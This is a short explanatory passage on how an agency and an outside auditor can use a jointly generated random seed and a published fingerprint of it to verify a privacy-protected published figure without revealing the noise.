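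Cryptography can partly solve this problem. Before the filing deadline, the agency and an outside auditor each contribute to a long random number, called a seed, which the program will use to generate the noise. The agency publishes a fingerprint of the seed, a short code that doesn't reveal the seed and that no other seed could feasibly match. After the figure is published, the auditor, who has access to the filings, reruns the program with the same seed and confirms that it produces that figure. The seed must stay secret permanently.

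The auditor's public report should state only whether the agency followed the procedure. Saying that the latest count was close to the true value would reveal something about the noise, and the ledger would not record that privacy loss.
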